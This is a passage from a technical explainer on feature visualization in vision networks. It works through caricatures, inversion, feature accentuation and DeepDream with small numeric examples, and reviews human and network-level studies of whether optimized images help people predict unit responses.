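An exact copy scores best under inversion. The dot product is highest for (7, 0) because an increase in the first channel adds three times as much to it as the same increase in the second, but the second channel's pattern is lost. The cosine-weighted version is highest for (6, 2), which doubles both activations and keeps their proportions.

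Mahendran and Vedaldi included caricatures in their 2016 paper on inversion and credited DeepDream as the inspiration. They divided the dot product by the squared length of the target, so that the photograph scores exactly 1, and penalized unnatural images in the same way as for inversion.

The first is to set the target's negative values to zero. Suppose the activations before the ReLU are (3, −2) and serve as the target unchanged. Lowering the second channel to −10 would then raise the dot product from 13 to 29 without increasing either activation. With the target (3, 0), only the first channel affects the dot product. This step makes no difference after a ReLU.

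The second is to start from the photograph instead of from noise. This makes the caricature easy to compare with the original, but details that the layer ignores may remain because nothing removes them. A fox that is still visible in the caricature is therefore not evidence that the layer responds to foxes, and only the changes from the photograph are informative. Starting from noise avoids this problem but produces a less familiar picture.

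### Caricatures of a fox at different depths

Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox with the layers of VGG-M:

| Layers of VGG-M | Main change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| First block | More saturated colors |
| conv2 | Long, linear structures |
| conv4 | Round structures |
| conv5 | The fox's head |
| Fully connected layers | Mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background |

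They report similar results for other photographs and for the deeper network VGG-VD-16.

The strong colors in the first block are weak evidence about its features, because raising the contrast of any photograph easily strengthens a nearly linear layer's response to it. Limits on pixel values keep the contrast from rising indefinitely.

The extra heads probably appear because the fully connected layers have no grid of positions. In a convolutional layer, the target specifies how strongly each channel should respond at each position, so a head in the wrong position matches poorly unless the receptive fields are large. In a fully connected layer, a second head may raise the same activations as the first. Inversions from these layers also contained several copies of an object, which is further evidence that the layers lose much of the information about position.

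### Between inversion and exaggeration

A researcher can also combine the two objectives. *The Mind's Eye* (2021) maximizes a dot product and adds a term that keeps the image's activations close to a target. It takes its targets from groups of photographs instead of a single one, so each image shows one facet. The program reduces the activations for many photographs to two dimensions, divides them into clusters, and computes a target for each cluster, giving the most weight to photographs near the center.

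If both terms use the same target t, the combination has a simple interpretation. With μ as the weight of the distance term,

a · t − μ‖a − t‖² = −μ‖a − (1 + 1/(2μ)) · t‖² + a constant

Maximizing the combined objective therefore amounts to inverting an enlarged target. With μ = 1, the best activations are 1.5 times the target, and with μ = 0.1 they are 6 times the target. A large μ gives an ordinary inversion, while a very small μ gives something close to a caricature. Unlike the plain dot product, this objective lets the researcher choose how far to exaggerate.

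Lucid's caricature function lets the user set the power of the cosine. TensorFlow's *Lucid Modelzoo* notebook applies the function to InceptionV4, a later relative of InceptionV1, using a picture of a dog and a cat. It sets the power to 0, so the cosine has no effect and the example maximizes the plain dot product. The function is confusingly named "feature_inversion", even though it doesn't minimize a distance.

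Whichever version the program uses, the finished image may not have the activations it was optimized for. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, note that this is generally true of activation maximization, so they work backward from a given image to the target that would produce it. They can compute this target directly, without a search, because the gradient with respect to the pixels is linear in the target, apart from a scaling factor.

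A simpler check for a caricature is to compare its activations with the photograph's. If the dot product of the two activation vectors is twice the photograph's dot product with itself, and the cosine between them is 0.5, then the caricature's vector must be 2/0.5 = 4 times as long as the photograph's. Its component along the photograph's vector is only twice as long as that vector, while its component at right angles is about 3.5 times as long. Most of the caricature's response would then not be an exaggeration of the original.

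### Why a caricature differs from DeepDream

The caricature objective and DeepDream's sum of squares have the gradients

caricature: Σ_i a⁰_i · ∇a_i

DeepDream: 2 Σ_i a_i · ∇a_i

If both start from the photograph, a equals a⁰ at first, so the gradients differ only by a factor of 2. With the same step size in pixels, the two programs make the same first change. The cosine-weighted objective also produces this change, because the cosine starts at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero.

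This result requires activations after the ReLU and no penalty on the image. It holds for the squared DeepDream objective in *Feature Visualization*, but not for the plain mean in TensorFlow's DeepDream tutorial.

After the first step, the two programs differ because DeepDream weights each unit by its current activation, while the caricature keeps the original activations as weights. Suppose that two units both start at 2 and depend on separate patches of the image. One step raises the first unit by its weight and the second by half its weight, because the second unit's patch is harder to improve.

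| Step | DeepDream | Ratio | Caricature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 1.3 | (4, 3) | 1.3 |
| 2 | (8, 4.5) | 1.8 | (6, 4) | 1.5 |
| 4 | (32, 10.1) | 3.2 | (10, 6) | 1.7 |
| 10 | (2,048, 115) | 17.8 | (22, 12) | 1.8 |

The ratio between the units' activations grows without limit in DeepDream, but in the caricature it approaches 2, because one unit's activation is twice as easy to raise as the other's. Rescaling every step, as the DeepDream notebook does, slows the growth, but the stronger unit still gets an increasing share of each step.

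DeepDream and caricatures also treat new patterns differently. A unit with zero activation for the original photograph starts with zero weight in both methods. If a change to the image activates that unit, DeepDream begins to amplify it, and a faint bird can grow into a detailed one. In a caricature, the unit's weight stays at zero, so a new bird grows only if it excites units that were already active. A caricature is therefore better evidence about the original photograph, although the extra fox heads show that it can still add objects.

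### Does the choice of axes matter?

Olah has claimed that caricatures have two advantages over images of single neurons: they are "basis-free", meaning that they don't depend on which axes we use to describe the activation space, and they are comparable between models. He made these claims in working notes, not a paper, on Lucid's GitHub repository, which has been read-only since April 2024. In a companion note on another method, *Research: Neuron Mechanics*, he asks readers to treat the work like unpublished research described in a seminar.

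The first claim is correct for rotations. If Q is a rotation, then

(Qa) · (Qa⁰) = aᵀQᵀQa⁰ = a · a⁰

because QᵀQ = I. Lengths don't change either, so the cosine-weighted version gives the same image as before. The image for a single neuron would change completely, since the rotated axis stands for a different mixture of channels. This makes caricatures useful for layers in which features don't align with neurons, because nobody has to find the right directions first.

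Rescaling a channel does change the caricature, however. Suppose we multiply one channel by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for it by 10. The network's output stays the same, even with a ReLU in between, because max(0, 10u) = 10 · max(0, u). But the channel's term in the dot product becomes 100 times as large. The next table shows the effect on two possible images.

| | Original scale | Dot product | First channel × 10 | Dot product |
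|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1, 3) | | (10, 3) | |
| Image A | (4, 3) | 13 | (40, 3) | 409 |
| Image B | (1, 5) | 16 | (10, 5) | 115 |

After the rescaling, image A replaces image B as the better caricature. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore give different caricatures of the same photograph.

Whitening, which Carter and colleagues used for the Activation Atlas, would remove this dependence. The objective becomes a · C⁻¹a⁰, where C holds the average product of every pair of channels over many photographs. If an invertible matrix M changes a to Ma, it also changes C to MCMᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

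(Ma)ᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹(Ma⁰) = aᵀC⁻¹a⁰

The caricature then depends on the photographs used to compute C instead of on the scale of the channels. Adding a cosine term that uses unwhitened lengths would make it depend on that scale again.

Setting negative values to zero also makes the objective depend on the choice of axes again. Suppose the photograph's activations before the ReLU are (3, −1). In the original axes, the target becomes (3, 0), so the second channel has no effect on the objective. After a 45° rotation, the same activations are (2.83, 1.41), and neither value is set to zero. Rotating this target back gives (3, −1), so lowering the second channel's value increases the objective. Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is therefore basis-free only if the rotation neither adds nor removes negative values. Olah's claim fits the plain dot product better.

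### Comparing caricatures from different models

Caricatures should be easier to compare across networks than channel visualizations, because any vision model can process the same photograph. Channel 476 of one network has no natural counterpart in another, so comparing their visualizations shows little about how the networks differ. Lucid made caricature comparisons practical by offering 27 vision models through the same programming interface.

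But the researcher still has to choose a layer in each network, and layers with similar names can be poor matches. Mahendran and Vedaldi show caricatures from conv5 of VGG-M and conv5_3 of VGG-VD-16. conv5 is the fifth convolution in its network and has a receptive field of 139 pixels, while conv5_3 is the thirteenth and has a receptive field of 196 pixels. Their activation maximization images suggest that conv4_3 and conv5_1 of VGG-VD-16 are closer matches for conv5 of VGG-M, because their patterns looked about as complex. The patterns in conv5_3 were significantly more complex. A difference between the conv5 and conv5_3 caricatures may therefore reflect the depth of the layers instead of what the networks have learned.

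Architecture can also affect the optimization. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the unusual colors in images from VGG-VD-16 to its lack of normalization layers. Making caricatures from every layer of both networks would show whether they differ at every depth, and repeating this from several random starts would show how much the results vary by chance.

Even a good match covers only one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes this as a major weakness of visualizing the activations for one input. Two networks may produce similar caricatures of a fox but respond very differently to cars. Researchers comparing networks should use a varied set of photographs and choose them before seeing the results.

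### Attributive caricatures

An ordinary caricature exaggerates everything that excites the layer, whether or not it affects a particular decision. An *attributive caricature* accounts for how much each activation contributes to a chosen class or unit, again estimated as activation times gradient.

Suppose that a photograph gives three channels, for fur, grass and wheels, the activations (5, 4, 1), and that the gradients of the "dog" logit are (2, 0, −1). The contributions are then (10, 0, −1). If the gradients stay fixed, there are at least two ways to use them:

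| Objective | Weight on fur | Weight on grass | Weight on wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caricature | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Contributions as the target for the activations | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| New contributions · original contributions | 20 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary caricature adds almost as much grass as fur. Both attributive versions ignore grass, but they differ for wheels, which count as evidence against a dog. Using the contributions as the target removes wheels and makes the image more typical of the class. Matching the contributions exaggerates wheels slightly, because wheels affected the logit even though they lowered it. The attribution inversions of Hamblin, Saha and colleagues show evidence for and against in separate images.

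These weights are only as reliable as the gradients, which in a deep network change along with the image. An activation that hardly matters for the photograph may therefore matter a lot for its caricature. Keeping the photograph's gradients fixed makes the caricature show what mattered for the original decision, while recomputing them changes the objective as the image changes, as in DeepDream.

### Accentuating one feature

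In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), Hamblin and colleagues introduced a way to accentuate a single feature in a photograph, to explain why a unit responds to that photograph. Ordinary feature visualization starts from noise and tends to produce similar images each time. If the photograph activates the unit for some other reason, those images don't explain the response. Starting from the photograph can show how the feature appears there, and accentuating the same channel in several photographs can reveal several of its facets.

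The objective is

f(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where f is the activation of the chosen feature and g gives the activations of another layer, usually an early one. The feature can be a class logit, a unit or any direction. The second term penalizes images that g distinguishes from the photograph x₀, and λ sets its strength.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Start from the photograph.
2. At each step, make 16 random crops of the current image, including both small and large ones, and add a little noise to them.
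3. Crop the photograph in the same way, so that the penalty compares matching parts.
4. Average the objective over the crops, and change the image to raise it.
5. Repeat for about 100 steps.

Small crops make details sharper, but using only small crops scatters tiny, unrelated objects across the image. A step size that works well when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph in the first few steps that it never returns.

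Without a penalty, the changes spread across the whole image, as in DeepDream, while a strict penalty makes them too small to see, as in an adversarial example. Earlier methods that produced convincing changes relied on a network trained to resist adversarial examples or on a separate generative model. Accentuation needs neither, so a realistic detail can't have come from a generator.

The choice of λ can determine whether the photograph changes at all. Suppose that a small change increases the distance by d and the feature's activation by k·d. The objective then changes by (k − λ)·d. If λ is greater than k for every possible change, no nearby image improves the objective, so the photograph stays as it is. With a squared distance, some change of size k/(2λ) would always increase the objective.

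Hamblin and colleagues found that λ affects the picture only within a limited range. Above this range, the result looks like the photograph, and below it, the result looks like an image made without the penalty. They tested 50 photographs in InceptionV1 and VGG11, raising each photograph's second-highest class logit. The useful range differed between the two networks but varied little between photographs, so a researcher may need to find it only once for each network and layer.

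### Measuring distance in an early layer

The choice of g has a large effect. A penalty on pixel differences leaves a faint pattern over the entire image, especially in the background, because pixel distance does not measure how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

Consider three images of 100 pixels each: one uniformly dark at 0.4, one uniformly lighter at 0.5, and one with stripes of both shades. The distance between the two uniform images is 1. The striped image is only 0.71 away from either, because half its pixels match. A person would hardly notice the difference between the uniform images but could easily see the stripes. Early filters in a network also respond strongly to edges, so faint stripes add a lot to the distance when it is measured between those filters' responses.

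A penalty in an early layer concentrates the changes on the relevant parts of the photograph, while one in a late layer distorts the image, making it look much like an inversion from that layer. Hamblin and colleagues used mixed3a in most of their experiments. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the network's depth and adjusted λ for each network.

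### Where the feature is and what it looks like

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a class or unit is in a photograph, but not what the network detects there. For example, a photograph of an iguana excites several class logits in InceptionV1, and the heatmaps for two of these classes may highlight the same region. For each class, accentuation turns the iguana into an example of that class, so the viewer can see which details it starts from.

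This is especially helpful for misclassified photographs. In one case, the network classified a barber shop as a truck, and accentuation suggested that it had treated a wrinkled curtain as the truck's side. In another, it classified a photograph of archery as a chainsaw. It seemed to treat the arrows' orange tips as the handle and their gray shafts as the blade. These explanations are plausible, but the images alone don't confirm them. A direct test would be to replace the curtain in the original photograph and check whether "truck" is still the top prediction.

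Accentuation can also produce a feature that was never in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues raised the logits that the iguana photograph inhibited most, and in one result the iguana resembled a school bus. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something like a school bus in the original. A viewer could also make the opposite mistake, because accentuation may hardly change a photograph that already shows a near-perfect example of the feature. The amount of change doesn't measure how strongly the feature was present.

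Using a heatmap as a mask makes changes visible only where the original photograph contained evidence for the feature. The heatmap's scale matters. If each heatmap's colors run from its own lowest value to its own highest, a photograph full of bananas and one without any both have a bright region, even if the highest value is 100 in the first and 2 in the second.

Hamblin and colleagues instead collect heatmap values from many photographs and choose two percentiles, P₁ and P₂. For a value u, the mask's opacity is

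0 if u ≤ P₁, (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if u lies between them, and 1 if u ≥ P₂

With P₁ = 20 and P₂ = 80, the change is fully visible at a value of 100, half visible at 50, and hidden at 2. The bananas would appear, while the photograph without bananas would stay unchanged.

The finished picture combines two explanations, the heatmap and the optimized image, and either can be wrong. If the heatmap highlights the wrong region, the mask may hide the relevant change and reveal an irrelevant one. Even if the region is right, the optimizer may add details there that had nothing to do with the original response. Showing the unmasked image and the heatmap as well would let readers check both.

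### Does the network process accentuated images normally?

An accentuated image could look natural but excite the feature in an unusual way. To test for this, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, each toward its own class. At each layer, they measured the correlation between each accentuated image's activations and those of other photographs of the class. They left out the original photograph because its activations would be similar anyway.

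Ordinary feature visualizations correlated poorly with photographs in most layers. Accentuated images correlated well with photographs, on average better than the photographs did with each other. Hamblin and colleagues therefore call the accentuated images "super-natural". With λ = 0, these images became more like ordinary feature visualizations. A very large λ worked well in early layers but less well in later ones, and intermediate values worked best.

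Exaggerating the class can produce these high correlations without making accentuated images more natural than photographs. Suppose that each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an independent pattern of equal strength that is unique to that photograph. The activations of two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation doubles the shared pattern in one of them, its correlation with an ordinary photograph rises to 0.63. This happens even if the exaggerated activations are larger than any photograph would cause.

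The test also used the easiest case, in which the network already assigns the photograph to the target class, so we can't conclude that accentuating the barber shop toward "truck" follows a normal path through the network. Repeating the measurement for misclassified photographs and hidden units would cover the cases where people most need an explanation.

Another check replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. An explanation that stays the same after this change can't depend on what the network has learned, and some heatmap methods fail the test. With the original network, accentuation changed a photograph of a junco, a small bird, toward four chosen classes. As more layers became random, the changes became seemingly arbitrary and eventually stopped. Accentuation passes this test, but the final stage is weaker evidence. Random weights change the size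 of the activations, so the fixed penalty may have prevented all changes.

### A test with people

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether accentuation helps people predict a unit's responses. They used 50 random units from mixed4e, and for each unit they prepared a trial like this:

1. Find the part of a photograph that activates the unit most.
2. From the 1,000 strongest responses, choose the one whose activations at that position are least similar to those in step 1. This is the target image, which probably excites the unit for a less typical reason.
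3. Choose two new images that are about equally similar to the target, one that strongly activates the unit and one that leaves it at zero.
4. Ask participants which of the two activates the unit.

One group saw an accentuated version of the target as an explanation, another saw the top photograph from step 1, and a third had no explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Standard error | Units for which it did best |
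|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top photograph | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

Without an explanation, people were right about half the time, as expected, since both new images resembled the target. Accentuation did 2.5 percentage points better than the top photograph, and the paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.021). But a difference that small wouldn't normally be significant with standard errors of about 5 points. The discrepancy may arise because the standard errors describe variation between units, while the significance test compared participants. If so, the result would probably hold for new participants with the same units, but it might not hold for other units. The paper also gives a total of 298 participants, although its three groups add up to 293.

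The design also favours accentuation, because the accentuated image starts from the target while the top photograph was chosen to look unlike it. A fairer comparison would use another photograph that strongly activates the unit and resembles the target. Even with this advantage, people who saw accentuated images were wrong in more than 40% of trials, and for 17 of the 50 units, people did at least as well with no explanation.

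Hamblin and colleagues warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. A unit may rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a background that often accompanies an object. Revealing this may require an image that differs greatly from the photograph, which the penalty discourages. Relaxing the penalty would make such a cue easier to find, but the result would be less informative about the original photograph.

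## What the images let people predict, and what an extreme input leaves out

People usually look at an optimized image to learn what a unit responds to in ordinary photographs. If maximizing a channel produces dog heads, they conclude that dog heads in photographs activate the channel. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The network processes the optimized image in much the same way as a photograph.
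- Whatever activates the unit most strongly also accounts for its weaker responses.
- People correctly identify the feature that the image shows.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a clear, realistic picture of a flag would be a poor guide to CLIP's East Africa unit, because something other than flags seems to cause its medium activations.

### Choosing between two photographs

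In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of whether optimized images help people predict responses inside a network. They optimized images for channels in InceptionV1 and used the kind of task that Colin and colleagues later used to compare neurons with learned directions. The nine strongly activating and nine minimally activating examples were optimized images in some trials and photographs in others. Of the two new photographs, one came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

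In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference.

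When people see both the most and least activating examples, they can also answer by ruling out the photograph that resembles the least activating ones. In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the most activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking (the 25,000th of 50,000), which give little or no information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. An earlier study had found the ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret (83% against 80%), but the vision transformer comes out ahead when each network's score is compared with these baselines.

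Elimination can't explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results, though. In some trials, people saw one optimized image and no minimally activating examples, and they still answered correctly 64% of the time, compared with 73% when they saw one photograph instead. So optimized images contain useful information about a channel, but less than photographs do for this task.

The task favours photographs, since both the examples and the test images are extreme photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to describe how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to test people on photographs, but, as in the fish-scale example, matching whole photographs doesn't show whether they know which part causes the response.

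### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimization in *Feature Visualization* is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, optimized images should help people predict how the response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction with 323 people online and two of the researchers. They again used InceptionV1 and the channel objective. For each channel, they made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. They placed one square where it reduced the channel's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

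| Help available | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other combinations | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy with the main object least covered | 63% |
| Rule: pick the copy whose square hides the least varied pixels | 63% |

The other combinations were a mixture of photographs and optimized images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Every kind of example helped significantly compared with none, but optimized images had no significant advantage over the others. Participants who saw optimized images did only about four percentage points better than two rules that ignore the channel. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so the participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain the results.

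This is evidence against a large advantage in finding causes, but the test is coarse. The square covers about 16% of a 224-pixel image, enough to hide both a dog's eyes and its snout, so someone who had learned from an optimized image that only the snout matters might gain nothing from knowing it. Smaller squares, or edits that remove one feature and leave its neighbours, would be a better test.

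A more recent experiment suggests that how the program restricts the image also matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the occlusion task with 174 participants to compare, for class units, images in the style of *Feature Visualization* with images from a newer method, MACO. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. MACO fixes the strength of each wave to that of a typical image and optimizes only the waves' positions. The MACO images helped people significantly more. The weak results from 2021 may be partly due to the older method, although class units and hidden channels could also differ.

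### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on a much larger scale. They collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. People who saw photographs as examples chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

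Optimized images were consistently less helpful than photographs. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial changes made its optimized images significantly more useful, but photographs still did far better. One step in a published method for making optimized images for vision transformers seemed hard to justify, so the researchers did not use it, and the comparison mainly covers convolutional networks.

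They then made the task harder for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same examples but took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell close to chance when the examples were optimized images and also dropped sharply when they were photographs.

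This is the best evidence that extreme examples are a poor guide to the rest of a unit's range. Borowski and colleagues had already warned that a feature that activates a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum might never appear in an optimized image.

The drop could also occur if the unit responds to the same feature throughout, but that feature is smaller or partly hidden in images that activate it less. Zimmermann and colleagues favour the view that the unit behaves similarly across the levels they tested, because the distribution of its activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars over the same range can also have a single peak. Labelling photographs from the whole range of activations, as Goh and colleagues did for a few CLIP units, would be a better test.

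People may also misread an image without noticing. In Colin and colleagues' 2026 tests of locating and describing features, participants couldn't answer by elimination, because there was no second photograph to rule out. They rated their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, but its score for locating features was the lowest of the six models, at 71 on a scale where chance is 50. A supervised transformer of similar size scored 86, with an average confidence of 3.61. Participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results don't show how much the optimized image contributed.

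### Whether the network processes the images like photographs

The human experiments can't show whether an optimized image passes through the network like a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with images that maximize InceptionV1's class units. At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and an optimized image with a photograph of its class. They rescaled the results like this:

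score = (image with same-class photograph − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

The score is 1 if the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. For example, if the correlations were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the optimized image and photographs of its class, the score would be 0.1.

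Scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may have unusual low-level features, but argue that it should at least match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural images.

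The test shows a difference in processing, but the conclusion may be too strong. The correlation counts all of a layer's activations, whether or not they affect the class. Photographs of airplanes often include blue sky, so an image of only airplane parts would score lower for leaving it out, even though leaving out such accompaniments is supposed to be the advantage of optimization. Comparing only each activation's contribution to the class logit would be fairer. On a similar measure, Hamblin and colleagues' accentuated images did resemble photographs, so the result also depends on where the optimization starts.

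Zhou and colleagues describe a more general reason why an optimum may be unlike ordinary inputs. The most probable point in a distribution can be far from typical. If we draw each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-pixel color image independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image has 0 everywhere, so its length as a vector is 0. But almost every image drawn this way has a length of about 388. A better penalty for unnatural images therefore doesn't guarantee a typical image, because the program still searches for a maximum.

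Görgün and colleagues avoid this by matching the activations of reference photographs. This also makes repeated patterns less likely, because they would produce more high activations than the photographs do. The resulting images should do better on Geirhos and colleagues' check, but a good score would be less informative because the objective rewards similar activations.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images are misleading, with almost no effect on how it classifies photographs.

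### What a maximum can prove about other inputs

Suppose we know the images that maximize and minimize a function f, along with its values there, f_max and f_min. If we predict that f(x) for a new image x is the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, we can't be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, or even a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, because many different functions share the same extremes.

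This can happen with as few as two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

| Image | f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Black minimizes both functions and white maximizes both, but the two functions have almost opposite values for the third image. So knowing that a unit is linear isn't enough to predict its value for a new image. Of the function types Geirhos and colleagues list, only constant functions and linear functions of a single number allow accurate prediction. If the function can change only slowly between images, and we know how slowly, we can at least tell which extreme a new value is closer to.

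However, the result for linear functions depends on how the program restricts the image. If it fixed the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, instead of limiting each pixel, each function's best image would show its weights, so the images for f and g would differ.

The proof also concerns the worst possible image, not the average photograph. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, so people can make useful predictions without a guarantee. Photographs offer no guarantee either, because knowing an arbitrary function's value for nine photographs doesn't determine its value for a tenth.

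### Why photographs aren't enough

The photographs that most activate a unit can also mislead, because they may all show one facet of what it responds to or share the same irrelevant background. Zhou and colleagues point out that if you instead collect every photograph above some activation threshold, most will barely exceed it, because high activations are rare.

For example, suppose the number of photographs falls tenfold each time the activation rises by 1. Then 90% of photographs above a threshold of 5 have activations between 5 and 6. A slightly higher threshold would remove many of them and could make the feature seem to mean something else. Zhou and colleagues' alternative is to sample images with a smooth preference for high activation, which avoids a sharp cutoff. If the preference grew by a factor of √10 for each unit of activation, 68% of the sampled images above 5 would fall between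 5 and 6.

Even if photographs are better for prediction, optimized images can suggest hypotheses to test with photographs, as they did for the fur detector in mixed4a. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using optimized images to explore a network, always together with other evidence, but not to confirm a claim about it.

Showing both kinds of image doesn't always help. In the 2021 occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, five photographs and four optimized images helped participants no more than nine of either kind alone. The benefit may come from using one kind to check an idea suggested by the other, but participants weren't asked to do this.

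### Tuning the pictures by eye

According to an essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a feature visualization program adjusts pixels to increase an objective, while researchers adjust the objective and other settings until the pictures make sense to them. The essay compares the researchers' adjustments to reanalysing data until a result becomes statistically significant. If researchers keep only the settings that give clear pictures, those pictures can't confirm that the network has learned features people can understand.

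The clearest example is high-frequency noise, which researchers suppress because nobody can interpret it. The essay points out that nobody has proved these patterns irrelevant to how classifiers handle real photographs.

The same criticism applies to the choice of objective. *Feature Visualization* prefers logits to probabilities because the images look better, and Carter and colleagues rejected clustering for their atlas partly because its icons looked worse. These may be good choices, but an image's looking better isn't evidence that it is more accurate.

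Fixing the procedure in advance removes much of this freedom. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) chose units at random and used the same automatic rules to set the most important optimization settings for each network. Optimization stopped when an image reached a chosen level of activation, and a search set the strength of the term that makes images differ. Selecting the clearest units may not change the results much. Borowski and colleagues found that channels hand-picked for interpretability did only slightly better than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. But they used the same visualization method for both, so this doesn't show how much tuning the method matters.

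The essay still treats the research as worthwhile, as long as readers remember that an image tuned this way shows the part of a unit's behavior that is easiest to understand.

### Which objectives the tests cover

Almost all of this evidence concerns two objectives.

| Objective | Test | Result for optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| Channel average | Choosing between photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Better than chance, worse than photographs |
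| Channel average | Predicting the effect of occlusion (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) | About as good as photographs |
| Hidden units in newer networks | Choosing between photographs (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) | Worse than photographs, near chance for less extreme ones |
| Class score | Predicting the effect of occlusion (*Sparks of Explainability*) | MACO better than the older style |
| Class score | Similar processing to photographs (Geirhos and colleagues) | Little similarity before the last third of the network |
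| Learned direction | Locating and describing features (Colin and colleagues) | Not tested separately from photographs |

Studies outside this group include only one test of accentuation, which found a small benefit, and one test of inhibiting images, which used clustered directions. Most of their comparisons of neurons with learned directions relied on photographs.

None of these experiments tests inversions, caricatures, or images made for a single position, a pair of units or a chosen facet. Borowski and colleagues name single neurons and combinations of units as subjects for future work. The single-position case matters most in practice, because *Feature Visualization* recommends it for mixed4c. Repeating the occlusion task in that layer with both kinds of image would show whether that advice improves people's predictions.

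Inversions and caricatures need different tasks because they show how a layer responds to one photograph, not what a unit responds to in general. For a caricature, the task could be to predict which of two edits to the original photograph would change the layer's activations more.
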